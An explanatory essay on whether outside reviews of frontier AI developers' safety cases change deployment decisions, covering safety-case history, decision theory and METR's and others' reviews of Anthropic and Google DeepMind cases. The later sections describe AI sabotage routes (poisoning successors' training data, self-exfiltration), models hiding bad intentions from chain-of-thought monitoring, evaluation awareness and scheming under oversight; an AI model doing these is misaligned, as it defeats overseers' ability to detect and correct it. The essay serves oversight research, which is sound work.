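# Whether independent audits of AI developers' safety cases change deployment and funding decisions

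## What a safety case is, who reviews it and who decides

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Operators of nuclear plants, oil platforms and railways have written them for decades. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, now publish something similar. They explain why they believe a model will not, for instance, sabotage the company's own research or help someone build a biological weapon. People outside the company sometimes read these arguments and find them wrong or poorly supported, but the company still decides what to do with the model. Telling whether an outside finding changes that decision, or the funding behind it, requires knowing who has the power to decide and what would have happened without the review.

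### An argument that a doubt can defeat

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts: scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. The scope specifies the system, who can use it and with what safeguards. The objectives define "safe enough". In the paper's sketch of a case for an AI model, the yearly chance of an event that kills 1,000 people or more must stay below one in ten million. The arguments connect the objectives to the evidence, which is mostly test results and expert opinion. The developer has the burden of proof, because a system counts as unsafe until someone has argued convincingly that it is safe.

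Suppose a developer claims that its new model cannot give an untrained person meaningful help in making a biological weapon. The developer argues that the hard part of such a project is laboratory work, and that the model gives poor advice about it. Its evidence is a test in which the model scored far below working biologists on questions about laboratory protocols. A reviewer then notices that the questions cover textbook microbiology and hardly touch the troubleshooting at which amateurs fail. If that objection holds, the safety case fails because the developer has not shown that the model is harmless, though it may be.

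The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a guide from the developers' industry body, lists several flaws of this sort. A developer may treat a lack of evidence for a risk as evidence that the risk is absent, use the favourable results and dismiss the others, or assume too readily that attackers will miss a simple way round a safeguard. Anthropic has also reported gaps in its own evaluations. In the October 2024 entry of its public log of changes to its safety policy (Anthropic, 2026), it acknowledged that some evaluations had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as having it reason step by step. It thought the risk of having seriously underestimated that ability was low.

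### Where the practice came from

Safety cases grew out of British industrial accidents. A fire in 1957 at Windscale, a site that produced plutonium, led to the country's first Nuclear Installations Act and a nuclear inspectorate, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation*. *Regulatory reform*, a short history by the consultancy Risktec, traces the safety case to the Nuclear Installations Act of 1965. The practice spread much further after a fire destroyed the North Sea oil platform Piper Alpha on 6 July 1988, killing 167 people. Lord Cullen's public inquiry made 106 recommendations. The first, reproduced in Thompson and Taylor's *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* (2018), was that regulation should require every operator to submit a safety case for each of its installations. The government introduced this requirement in 1992. According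 to the Health and Safety Executive's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995), nobody could lawfully operate an installation on the UK continental shelf after 30 November 1995 until the Executive had accepted its safety case.

In the offshore industry, the body that reviews the safety case also decides. Nuclear sites work in much the same way. Their licences require operators to produce an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety. Inspectors look for a trail from claims through arguments to evidence, as described in the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022). AI developers have adopted safety cases, but mostly without a regulator that has a veto.

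The use of safety cases has spread, but how well they work is unsettled. Buhl and colleagues report that practitioners mostly consider them effective and critics say they give false assurance, with little empirical evidence either way.

### Testing a model, reviewing an argument, auditing a company

People use "audit" for almost anything an outsider does at an AI company. The word covers three activities, which can lead to opposite conclusions about the same model.

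Testing means running the model. Outsiders may repeat the developer's own tests, apply tests of their own design, or attack the safeguards as a criminal would. The Frontier Model Forum names METR, a non-profit that measures how much AI systems can do on their own, as one of the organisations that have built such tests. Testing shows how the model behaves, for example that a certain trick gets past a filter. It does not settle whether the developer was right to call the model safe, since the safety case may never have relied on that filter.

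In an independent review, by contrast, people outside the company check whether the developer's evidence supports its conclusion, looking for weak inferences and unstated assumptions. The Forum calls this "holistic review" and acknowledges its limits in its guide. Reviewers read documents that describe how safeguards should work, which may differ from how they do work, and without testing the model themselves they are unlikely to find new ways to break it. A review is adverse when the reviewers reject the case's conclusion or find the evidence inadequate. A finding that the model is dangerous gives the developer a reason to hold it back, whereas a finding that the developer has not shown it to be safe leaves room to reply that it probably is. On the strict view of the burden of proof, the second finding should be enough to hold the model back, but a company that judges its own case can be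 more lenient.

An audit checks facts and practices against a standard. For example, it might check whether the company ran the tests it promised on the dates it promised, and whether the right people signed off. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for an outside check of this kind about once a year. The check is limited to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so a developer could pass even if its safety case was wrong.

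An RAF Nimrod, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, and all 14 people aboard died. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, looks back on the inquiry he led into the loss. The manufacturers had written a safety case in which they declared the aircraft safe, although 40% of the risks remained open or poorly mitigated, including the fatal one. He found that audits of military safety cases tended to look at process and neglect substance. He also cited a former railway inspector who had told an earlier inquiry that auditors "chase paper trails" and seldom ask whether the safety case itself is adequate. An auditor who does ask that question is also doing a review, and the best outside work on AI models probably has to combine audit and review.

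### Deployment, thresholds and the Responsible Scaling Policy

A developer can deploy a model externally, by releasing it to customers or the public, or internally, by using it in its own work and systems. Internal deployment gets less attention but carries some of the most serious risks. A model that does much of a company's research could, if it pursued its own goals, interfere with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety. Anthropic describes this as the most likely near-term form of the danger. A developer can therefore cancel a public release and still leave much of the risk in place, because its engineers keep using the model.

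Developers govern both kinds of deployment through company-wide policies, usually called safety frameworks. A framework covers all of a developer's frontier models, while a safety case concerns one system. OpenAI describes its Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Anthropic's equivalent is the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary set of rules that links capability thresholds to safeguards, reports and reviews. Version 3.4 of the RSP took effect on 8 July 2026.

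A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer's policy requires stronger safeguards. The RSP has four. A model reaches the lowest when it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use known chemical or biological weapons. The other three concern novel chemical or biological weapons, misaligned AI systems (those that pursue aims their makers did not intend) in positions where sabotage could do lasting harm, and the automation of research, especially AI research.

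Crossing a threshold does not by itself stop a release. Under earlier versions of its policy, Anthropic committed to bringing the risk from its own models down to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Since the February 2026 rewrite, the policy has separated the measures Anthropic plans to take regardless of competitors from those it recommends to the whole industry, and Anthropic does not commit to following the recommendations unilaterally. It argues that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. A reviewer's finding therefore matters less, because proof that a model has crossed a threshold establishes only which safeguards and arguments the policy calls for.

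Anthropic has outsiders review its risk reports, which are published assessments of the catastrophic risk from its models. Much like a safety case, each report presents evidence about capabilities, describes the safeguards and draws a conclusion about the remaining risk. It also explains why Anthropic thinks the benefits justify that risk, which a conventional safety case need not do. Anthropic publishes the reports every three to six months, separately from model releases, although it promises an additional analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already assessed. Many of the models in a report are therefore already on sale when outsiders review it.

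### Who takes the decision

At Anthropic, in-house specialists draft the risk report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for deployment. Afterwards, they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body meant to hold the company to its public mission. The decision to go ahead needs approval from the board and the trust only when it relies heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the dangers that other companies' models already pose.

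OpenAI's *Paris summit update on voluntary commitments* (2025) describes an internal Safety Advisory Group, with members from several departments, that assesses risks and safeguards and makes recommendations to the company's leadership. A board committee above it, the Safety and Security Committee, oversees major releases. When the board set up the committee in May 2024, its role was to advise the full board, and the chief executive, Sam Altman, was one of the four directors who led it (OpenAI, 2024). The committee now belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit above the company, and Zico Kolter chairs it. OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices* gives one example of the committee's work, reviewing the safety assessment for the o1 model with the board.

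All of these people belong to the company or its governing bodies. An outside reviewer normally only advises, unless a contract or law grants further powers. Anthropic writes that it wants reviewers' judgments to carry weight with the public and with its employees. This fits how an advisory review has to work, which is by persuading the executives or people who can put pressure on them.

The timing makes it harder for outside reviewers to persuade decision-makers. Buhl and colleagues describe a sequence in which the developer writes the case, a reviewer examines it, and then someone makes the decision. Under the RSP, Anthropic's executives approve the risk report before it goes out for review. Anthropic sends it to outside reviewers within a week of giving it to the board and the trust, and asks for public comments within 30 days. The executives may have had some outside feedback on a draft,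 and Anthropic says it hopes to have full reviews finished before the board and the trust look at the report, but it has not yet made this a rule. A full review is mandatory only when a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version leaves out so much that a reader could not judge the conclusion. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, calls the first of those conditions a very high bar. The trust can also ask for a review on its own initiative.

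### Five grades of effect

A review can cause five kinds of change:

1. The document: the developer corrects, qualifies or extends its written case and does nothing else differently.
2. Safeguards: it adds or strengthens a protection, such as monitoring or a filter on dangerous requests.
3. Timing or conditions: it deploys the model later, to fewer people or with limits on use.
4. The decision to deploy: it abandons or withdraws a deployment that it would otherwise have gone through with.
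5. Funding: an investor, donor, insurer or government changes how much it pays, or on what terms.

The cost to the developer rises steeply across the first four outcomes. Adding a paragraph to the safety case takes an afternoon, while abandoning a release may cost a year's revenue from the model. Evidence that reviews often lead to added paragraphs is therefore very weak evidence that they ever stop a release. Funding is different because other people control it, and they may never read the review. Changes to the safety case are still worth recording because boards, regulators and later reviewers rely on it.

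### How to tell whether a review changed anything

A review changed a decision only if the decision would otherwise have been different. If a developer had already decided to delay a model before receiving a critical review, the review did not cause the delay. Observers can also miss a review's effect, because a company that expects a strict reviewer may strengthen its safeguards beforehand and then receive a mild review that seems to have changed nothing.

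The Health and Safety Executive had trouble isolating the effect of the offshore regulations when it evaluated them. Researchers from Aberdeen University asked 21 companies what had shaped their systems for managing safety. Nine acknowledged a direct influence of the new regulations. Of the other twelve, ten gave the main credit to Lord Cullen's report, which had recommended the regulations, and one respondent called the regulations' arrival a "happy coincidence". Even though the regulations were legally binding, a regulator enforced them and the companies answered anonymously, the researchers could not cleanly separate the effect of the law from that of the disaster and inquiry that came before it. The effect of a voluntary review of an AI model will usually be even harder to isolate.

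Dated drafts are the best evidence that a review changed a document. If a reviewer criticizes a claim in the draft and the published version drops it, the change is unlikely to be a coincidence, but outsiders seldom see the drafts. A developer's stated reasons for a change are easier to find but less trustworthy, because the developer benefits from crediting a reviewer with a change it had already planned and has some motive to keep quiet about one that embarrassed it. Deployment conditions that match the reviewer's proposals can also suggest the reviewer's influence, especially if the developer had never used such conditions before.

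Release dates are mainly useful for ruling out a review's influence on the decision to release a model. A review that arrived after the model went on sale cannot have changed that decision, though it might lead the company to withdraw the model or handle the next one differently. A launch delayed in the weeks after a bad review is harder to interpret, because companies also delay launches when they lack computing power or the product is not ready.

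## When a review should change a decision, in theory

A developer may have good reason to release a model after an adverse review. The reviewer's doubts might be too weak to outweigh the value of the release, or they might be strong enough to make it a bad bet for the public but still a good one for the company. A little decision theory can distinguish the two cases. The example uses made-up numbers because nobody has measured the actual quantities for a real AI model.

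### The cut-off

Suppose a system is either safe or unsafe, and the developer either deploys it or holds it back. Deploying brings a benefit B if the system is safe and a loss L if it is not. Holding it back brings zero. If p is the probability that the system is unsafe, deploying has an expected value of (1 − p) × B − p × L, which is above zero only when

p < B / (B + L).

If deploying a safe system gains 1 and deploying an unsafe one loses 5, deployment has a positive expected value only when the probability of "unsafe" is below one in six, or 0.167. A developer that puts this probability at 0.10 should deploy, for an expected value of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.40.

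Suppose a reviewer now reads the safety case, and gives an adverse review to 80% of unsafe systems and 20% of safe ones, since a safe system can have a badly argued case. Out of 1,000 systems, 100 are unsafe and 900 are safe, so the reviewer objects to 80 unsafe systems and 180 safe ones. An adverse review therefore raises the probability that a system is unsafe to 80 in 260, or 0.31. That is above the cut-off, so the developer should hold the system back even though it is still probably safe.

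A less discerning reviewer objects to 50% of unsafe systems and 40% of safe ones. Of the 410 systems that receive adverse reviews, 50 are unsafe, so the probability that such a system is unsafe is 0.12, and the developer should deploy it anyway. Obeying this reviewer would cut the expected value from 0.40 to 0.29, because the developer would give up 360 safe systems to avoid deploying 50 unsafe ones.

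The developer does better by following the strong reviewer's verdicts. If it deploys only the 740 systems that pass the review, 720 of them are safe and 20 are not, and the expected value per system reviewed rises from 0.40 to 0.62. The developer gives up the benefit of 180 safe systems but avoids 80 losses, each five times as large as the benefit of one safe system.

In this example, an objection should reverse the decision only if the reviewer objects to unsafe systems more than 1.8 times as often as to safe ones. The ratio is 4 for the strong reviewer and 1.25 for the weak one, so only the strong reviewer's objection should reverse it. A reviewer who objects to every system has a ratio of 1, so their objections should never change anyone's mind.

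### Whose loss counts

All of this assumes the developer counts the whole loss. If a model helps someone start an epidemic, most of the loss falls on people who have no stake in the company. Suppose the developer bears a fifth of it, so that L is 1 in its own calculation. Its cut-off then rises to 0.5, and the strong adverse review, at 0.31, is now well below it.

| Reviewer | Objects to unsafe systems | Objects to safe systems | Probability of "unsafe" after an adverse review | Best choice if the full loss counts | Best choice if the developer bears a fifth |
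|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 80% | 20% | 0.31 | Hold back | Deploy |
| Weak | 50% | 40% | 0.12 | Deploy | Deploy |

The developer in the right-hand column can agree with the whole review and still release the model, because heeding the strong reviewer would lower its own expected value from 0.80 to 0.70, even though it would raise the value to everyone from 0.40 to 0.62. Better reviewing could in principle make heeding the review worthwhile for the developer, but the reviewer would have to catch 80% of unsafe systems while objecting to fewer than 9% of safe ones. It is probably easier to change the developer's stake through legal liability, a regulator's veto or funders who withdraw. But funders have cut-offs of their own, and shareholders also bear only part of the loss, since they can lose no more than the price of their shares.

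The effect of a review also depends on the developer's initial probability. A developer that starts at 0.02 would move only to about 0.08 after the strong adverse review, and would deploy even if it counted the full loss. The reviewer and the developer may then agree about the flaw in the safety case but disagree about how dangerous such models generally are. A strict burden of proof settles that disagreement by rule, because it places every system above the cut-off at the start.

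Real developers also have more than two choices. A restricted release, to vetted customers only, might bring half the benefit and a fifth of the loss. If the full loss is counted, this is the best option when the probability of "unsafe" is between 0.11 and 0.33. Both adverse reviews in the example put the probability in that range, so both justify restricting the release, even the one from the weak reviewer, who could never justify cancelling it. If real choices look anything like this, reviews should change the conditions of a release much more often than they stop one. A developer that bears only a fifth of the loss would still release in full in both cases, because it would not prefer the restricted release until the probability reached 0.38.

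### Persuading with honest tests

So far we have treated the reviewer's accuracy as fixed. In practice the developer often influences it by deciding what the reviewer may examine or which tests to run. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows how much someone in the developer's position can gain from that choice when nobody lies and everybody reasons correctly.

Their example is a prosecutor facing a judge. Thirty per cent of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. If the investigation always uncovered the truth, the judge would convict 30% of defendants. The prosecutor gets more convictions with an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven of the innocent. Out of 100 defendants, it incriminates 30 who are guilty and 30 who are not. The prosecutor reports every result truthfully, and the judge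 knows exactly how the investigation works. The judge still convicts all 60, because an incriminated defendant is as likely to be guilty as innocent.

The same thing can happen with a safety test. A board that starts with a 30% probability that a model is unsafe, and whose cut-off is one in six, will not deploy without better evidence. A perfect test would clear 70 models in 100. The test design that best serves the developer passes all 70 safe models and 14 of the 30 unsafe ones. Exactly one in six of the 84 that pass is unsafe, so the board deploys them all. Each unsafe model causes a loss five times as large as the benefit from a safe one, so the 14 losses cancel the 70 benefits and the board gains nothing from the testing.

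Every model that fails this test is unsafe. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove a general version of this result. When the sender chooses the test design that serves it best, a receiver who takes the action the sender likes least is always certain that the action is right. A bad result from a test that the developer designed therefore deserves far more weight than a good one.

They also show that the sender gains only if the receiver would not already do what the sender wants. A developer whose board is content to release the model has no persuasive use for a review, which could only put the release at risk. It might still commission one to learn something, or to satisfy employees and the public. But voluntary reviews should be most common where someone with power still needs convincing, and a company that decides for itself under a lenient burden of proof may have nobody to convince.

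Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the sender cannot alter a result after it is produced. Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2022), in *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, relax that assumption. In their example, a head of state commissions a report from the central bank to persuade a firm to invest. With some probability she can dictate the bank's conclusion, and the firm cannot tell whether she has. If the bank is fully independent, she commissions a fairly vague report, which leaves the firm no better off than with no report. If the chance of independence is only two in three, a vague report no longer persuades the firm, and she has to commission one that would reveal everything. The firm's expected profit then rises from a quarter to a third. Below two in three, even the most revealing report cannot persuade the firm to make a large investment.

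A little suspicion of the reviewer can thus improve a review, because the developer has to offer better evidence to be believed, but slightly more can make the review worthless. In the example above, even a perfect test cannot persuade the board once the chance that the developer dictated a pass exceeds about 47%.

### Paying, choosing and silencing the reviewer

Economists have studied a similar conflict of interest in credit ratings, where the company that issues a bond pays the agency that rates it. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) models this transaction. The agency announces a fee, examines the bond and proposes a rating. The issuer pays only if it wants the rating published. Since no issuer will pay for a bad rating, the agency earns its fee only when it proposes a good one.

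In the model, the agency's only reason not to lie is that investors who catch it lying ignore its ratings from then on. It therefore rates everything "good" whenever the fee exceeds the loss it expects from damage to its reputation. Sophisticated investors learn nothing from such a rating, but trusting investors believe it and buy at inflated prices, which fund the fee.

Two features of the credit-rating model look worse when applied to AI. In the model, investors can always tell after a default whether the agency lied. But an AI system with a poor safety case will most likely never cause a catastrophe, so a reviewer who approves it is unlikely to be found out. Bolton and colleagues also find that agencies are more prone to inflate ratings for large or repeat issuers, and a reviewer of frontier AI has only a handful of possible clients.

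In the model, competition among reviewers often makes matters worse. Bolton and colleagues find that under a broad range of conditions two agencies serve the market less well than one, because the issuer can collect both opinions and publish the more favorable one. Skreta and Veldkamp (2009) show that this kind of shopping biases ratings even if every agency is honest. The issuer gains from it only when the agencies disagree. If one values an asset at 90 and the other at 110, the issuer publishes the 110. More complex assets leave more room for honest disagreement, which makes the bias larger. Skreta and Veldkamp use this to explain why ratings had become inflated only recently, although issuers had been paying for them since the 1970s. Safety cases for frontier models are also very complex, and competent people disagree about them in good faith.

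Shopping for a favourable review removes most of the information the review would otherwise carry, even when the reviewers are as strong as the one in the worked example. If the developer consults only one such reviewer, a favourable opinion lowers the probability that the system is unsafe from 0.10 to 0.027. If it consults ten who judge independently and publishes one favourable opinion, the probability falls only to about 0.09, because nearly every unsafe system will receive at least one favourable opinion from the ten. A reader who does not know about the other nine will still believe it is 0.027.

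A developer that can silence a reviewer can use the simpler method of suppressing an adverse review. If everyone knows that a review took place, they can infer from its absence that it was adverse, and the probability should rise to 0.31 just as if it had been published. The developer can prevent this by keeping the review itself secret. If outsiders think that only half of all systems get a review, the absence of a published one moves the probability to 0.14, which is still below the cut-off. To infer an adverse result from silence, outsiders need to know which reviews a developer has commissioned.

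Bolton and colleagues draw similar conclusions about remedies. If the issuer has to pay upfront, whatever the rating, the agency no longer has a reason to inflate it, but the issuer can still shop around. Preventing that requires publishing every rating an issuer solicits. Agencies paid upfront may also do careless work, since they earn the same for it, so someone may need to oversee their methods. Researchers have tested a change in auditors' pay in a randomised trial, which gives firmer evidence than a model.

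Proposals for AI have adopted parts of this. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that evaluators keep full editorial control and refuse payments that depend on the outcome, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds public registers of conflicts of interest and waiting periods for staff who move between auditors and the companies they audit. Reviewers' actual contracts may not follow these recommendations.

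### What developers do before the review

The prospect of a review can also change decisions. *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (Hossain, Chen and Chen, 2025) models this for drug approval. A regulator announces how strong the statistical evidence must be. A drug company, which knows more about its product than the regulator, then decides whether to run a trial and how many patients to enrol. It pays a fixed cost plus a cost per patient, and earns revenue only if the regulator approves the drug.

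Under any given standard, companies don't submit products they expect to fall below a certain level of effectiveness. If the regulator demands stronger evidence, that level rises and companies no longer submit weak products. They also hold back some good products that would earn too little to justify the trial, so a count of rejections leaves out both groups.

This kind of deterrence depends on failure being expensive. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (2022), an earlier paper in the same line of research, warns that companies can exploit a regulator who ignores their profit motive. If a useless drug has a one in twenty chance of passing by luck, a company profits on average from running a trial whenever approval is worth more than twenty times what the trial costs. An AI developer risks even less when it submits a weak safety case to a voluntary review and may keep the result private.

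Because AI developers can also improve a model or its safety case before submitting it, very different situations can produce the same record. Suppose ten models in a hundred would be unsafe if nobody expected a review:

- Developers expect a sharp reviewer and fix eight of the ten. The reviewer catches the other two. There are two adverse reviews, and if the developers heed them no unsafe model goes out.
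- Developers expect a timid reviewer and fix nothing. The reviewer objects to two of the ten. There are again two adverse reviews, and eight unsafe models go out.
- Developers submit only models whose cases they trust. The reviewer objects to two of those and never sees the rest. If deployment requires a review, the unsubmitted models stay on the shelf. If it does not, they go out unreviewed.

The last possibility is a familiar problem for statisticians. *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024) points out that a regulator has data only from companies that chose to apply, so the companies' strategy affects the evidence the regulator uses to judge its own performance.

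Expecting a review can also make a model less safe. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a company that builds a general-purpose AI system and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use. In one case, a modest safety minimum for the specialist alone leaves the final product less safe than no rule would. The specialist still has to meet the minimum, so the first company must be doing less because it expects the specialist to make up the difference. An AI developer could likewise leave faults for a reviewer to find, and if the reviewer missed some of them, the review would have made the model less safe.

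Successful deterrence also may not last, because a reviewer who rarely finds anything has less reason to look hard. A related result comes from the theory of inspection games, in which one side decides whether to break a rule and the other decides whether to pay for an inspection. Raising the penalty for a violation leads the inspector to inspect less often, and the compliance rate doesn't change, because it depends only on what the inspector gains from inspecting. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) applies this result to AI systems that check other AI systems. Harsher consequences for a failed review might therefore do little unless someone also rewards reviewers for finding faults.

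### Evidence that would tell deterrence from weakness

A second opinion on the favourable reviews would help most. A fresh reviewer would examine a sample of the approved cases without knowing the first verdict. They should find little if developers had already fixed the problems, but will find flaws if the first reviewer was timid or captured. One could also give reviewers a mix of sound safety cases and ones with planted errors, and count how many of each they reject. This would directly measure the 80% and 20% rates that the worked example assumed.

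Comparing dated drafts of a safety case from before and after a developer learns that a review is coming would show whether expecting scrutiny improves the case. A better test would choose some of a developer's cases at random and tell the developer in advance that outsiders will examine those and no others. Any difference in quality between the two groups would then be an effect of expecting a review. To detect withholding, outsiders would need a list of every model the developer sells or uses, including internal ones, and a list of every review it has commissioned.

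The first few reviews under a new arrangement are especially informative because developers have not yet learned what the reviewer objects to. A timid reviewer will find little from the start. If adverse findings are common at first and become rarer as the drafts improve, that suggests developers have adapted. The decline alone does not show this, since reviewers can also soften as they get to know a client.

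Comparisons between developers need similar care. In *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas*, Carpenter and Ting study a regulator who can veto a product after a better-informed company has experimented on it. When the period of experimentation is short, the regulator is more likely to approve bad products from companies that can experiment cheaply, which tend to be large, and to reject good products from small ones. When the period is long, the pattern reverses. A large developer may therefore have fewer adverse reviews than a small one because it can produce evidence more cheaply.

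These models come mostly from finance, law and drug approval. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) identifies a lot of room for game-theoretic work on safety cases based on tests of AI systems, and suggests starting with existing results in economics. Drug companies cannot approve their own products, but an AI developer may make the decision itself, so even an honest, public and well-founded verdict may go to a developer whose cut-off is 0.5.

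## Reviews of written safety cases at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, 2025 to 2026

Between October 2025 and October 2026, outsiders published detailed reviews of five arguments that AI developers had written about the safety of their own models. The non-profit METR wrote four of the reviews, all about Anthropic's models, and a team of specialists in safety engineering and AI wrote the fifth, about a Google DeepMind model. At least two reviews were unfavorable, and in both the reviewers criticized the evidence but did not conclude that the model was too dangerous to use. METR's questions led Anthropic to correct and rewrite parts of its arguments. But every model was already in use when its review appeared, and no reviewer had the power to withdraw it.

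### Ten weeks of drafts

Anthropic wrote its first argument of this kind in summer 2025, as practice for duties it might later take on under the RSP. The argument dealt with sabotage, in which a model acts on its own, against its makers' intentions, and so contributes to a later catastrophe. Anthropic considered nine ways this could happen, such as a model planting flaws in safety research, poisoning its successors' training data or copying itself out of the company. It concluded that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 was very low but not negligible, and gave three general reasons: Opus 4 was unreliable on long, complex tasks, it could not do such tasks while reliably hiding its reasoning, and it probably had no dangerous goals that persisted from one conversation to the next.

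METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) offers the clearest view of what such a review can change, because it includes an appendix on how the work went. The official review began on 20 August 2025 and ended with publication on 28 October. Anthropic gave the reviewers the full text, including the passages it meant to keep from the public, along with a draft critique by its own stress-testing team and some of the data behind earlier tests. The reviewers could question staff in writing and on calls. They also sent the company a checklist of assumptions to confirm, and asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, to check for misstatements. They had completed only one interview by the time of publication, and it revealed no substantial inconsistencies. They could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing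 had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models.

One checklist item led to an important correction. It concerned the chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. Developers read this text for signs of bad intentions. If training penalises a model for what it writes there, the model may learn to leave out bad intentions while still acting on them, which would make the text less informative. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When the reviewers asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

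Effects can rarely be traced this closely. The correction followed directly from a reviewer's question and weakened Anthropic's case, so the company was probably not already planning it. The account comes from METR, which has an interest in showing that its reviews work, but Anthropic read it before publication and asked for no changes.

The review may also have influenced how Anthropic trains its models, which would count as a change to safeguards. METR proposed that the company avoid unnecessary pressure on the chain of thought, and noted that Anthropic had suggested steps toward this for future models. Anthropic later published some information on how it dealt with the problem in three of its models. It may have acted on METR's advice or on what it found when it looked again.

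METR graded its objections by severity. Minor issues were very unlikely to change the report's conclusion, significant issues added real uncertainty about a claim but did not change the conclusion, and critical issues would probably affect it. An earlier version of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the published version lists 9 and 3. Some of those 12 were new, so more than 11 of the original 23 must have dropped out. METR credits Anthropic with addressing many of its points, but the counts don't distinguish the objections Anthropic answered from those METR merged or withdrew. Neither version had a critical issue, so by METR's own grading, nothing it found gave Anthropic a reason to reconsider deployment.

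Three significant issues remained. The reviewers thought a model might pursue a bad goal without ever stating it in its reasoning. They thought Anthropic underrated evaluation awareness, which is a model's ability to recognise a test and behave accordingly. They also could not tell how Anthropic had decided how complex an act of sabotage would have to be. They accepted the conclusion anyway, partly because Opus 4 was not capable enough for these gaps to matter much, a reason that gets weaker as new models become more capable.

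### Reassurance from a model already on sale

By February 2026 Anthropic had a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, and a new sabotage report for it. METR reviewed the 11 February version and a revision it received on 3 March, again with access to the unredacted text. It also used its own measurement of how long a software task the model could complete and its preliminary results from several unreleased tests (METR, 2026).

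Evaluation awareness was again the main point of dispute. The reviewers thought it might have weakened Anthropic's tests of the model's behaviour. They knew those tests had missed some low-severity misbehaviour, so they suspected there was more. They agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, but said they would have been less confident if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without major incidents or dramatic new demonstrations of ability.

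A few weeks without a visible incident are weaker evidence of safety if an unsafe model is unlikely to cause one. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model initially has a 0.10 probability of being unsafe. If an unsafe model has a 50% chance of causing a visible incident in its first month, a month without one lowers the probability to 0.053. If the chance is only 10%, the probability falls to 0.091. A model that is good at covert sabotage would avoid visible incidents, so the second figure is probably closer to the truth for hidden intentions. Public use is better evidence about ability, because many people test a new model's limits and would probably discover a large jump in ability within weeks.

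This evidence did not exist when Anthropic decided to release the model. METR says a reviewer giving the same opinion just before the launch would have been less confident in it.

METR relied even more on later evidence when it reviewed another of Anthropic's arguments about the same model. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very low risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research in any field. In its review, published in May, METR found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. Anthropic had relied on an internal survey about the use of the model, which the reviewers thought was weak evidence about the overall risk because the sample was too small, the questions were too coarse and their framing was poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no" when it summarised the results. METR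 had found in its own research that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

The reviewers also objected that Anthropic had considered only whether a model could fully automate AI research. This missed the possibility that a model might greatly speed up research well before that point, which could contribute to the same danger.

Had it relied on the original report alone, METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion. It accepted the conclusion because, since the release, its own evaluations had indicated that Opus 4.6 could not automate research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported the model doing so. Reviewers could in principle run such evaluations before a launch, but the absence of public reports is only informative once the public has the model.

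METR could not reject the February argument and wait for a better one, as a regulator with a veto could have, and by May the model had been on sale for about three months. The document could still be improved, but this was only partly successful. Anthropic planned a set of changes, and METR took them into account in a second review, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. The reviewers still did not think that the report adequately supported its conclusion. Editing could correct a miscounted survey answer, but it could not make up for the survey's small size.

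### How much stealth a disaster takes

Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, published in 2025, concerned scheming, the covert pursuit of aims that a model's developers did not intend. DeepMind claimed that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming. It argued that a model would need both stealth on a par with the most skilled humans and situational awareness, a working understanding of what it is and what circumstances it is in. DeepMind tested for both abilities and concluded that the model fell short. If severe harm does require both, a model that lacks either one is safe in this respect.

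The reviewers questioned that condition. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of six who each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, or roughly four person-months. They worked only from published material. DeepMind clarified the meaning of its main claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end.

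DeepMind had inferred the need for exceptional stealth from experience with people. Companies' supervision of their employees has been enough to stop all but the most skilled from sabotaging or taking over the company. DeepMind concluded that humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, so an AI under similar oversight would have to match the best human deceivers. It labelled its evidence for this premise "threat modelling and examples". Barrett and colleagues found little more in the paper than a short paragraph of analogy, with no formal threat modelling, worked examples or data.

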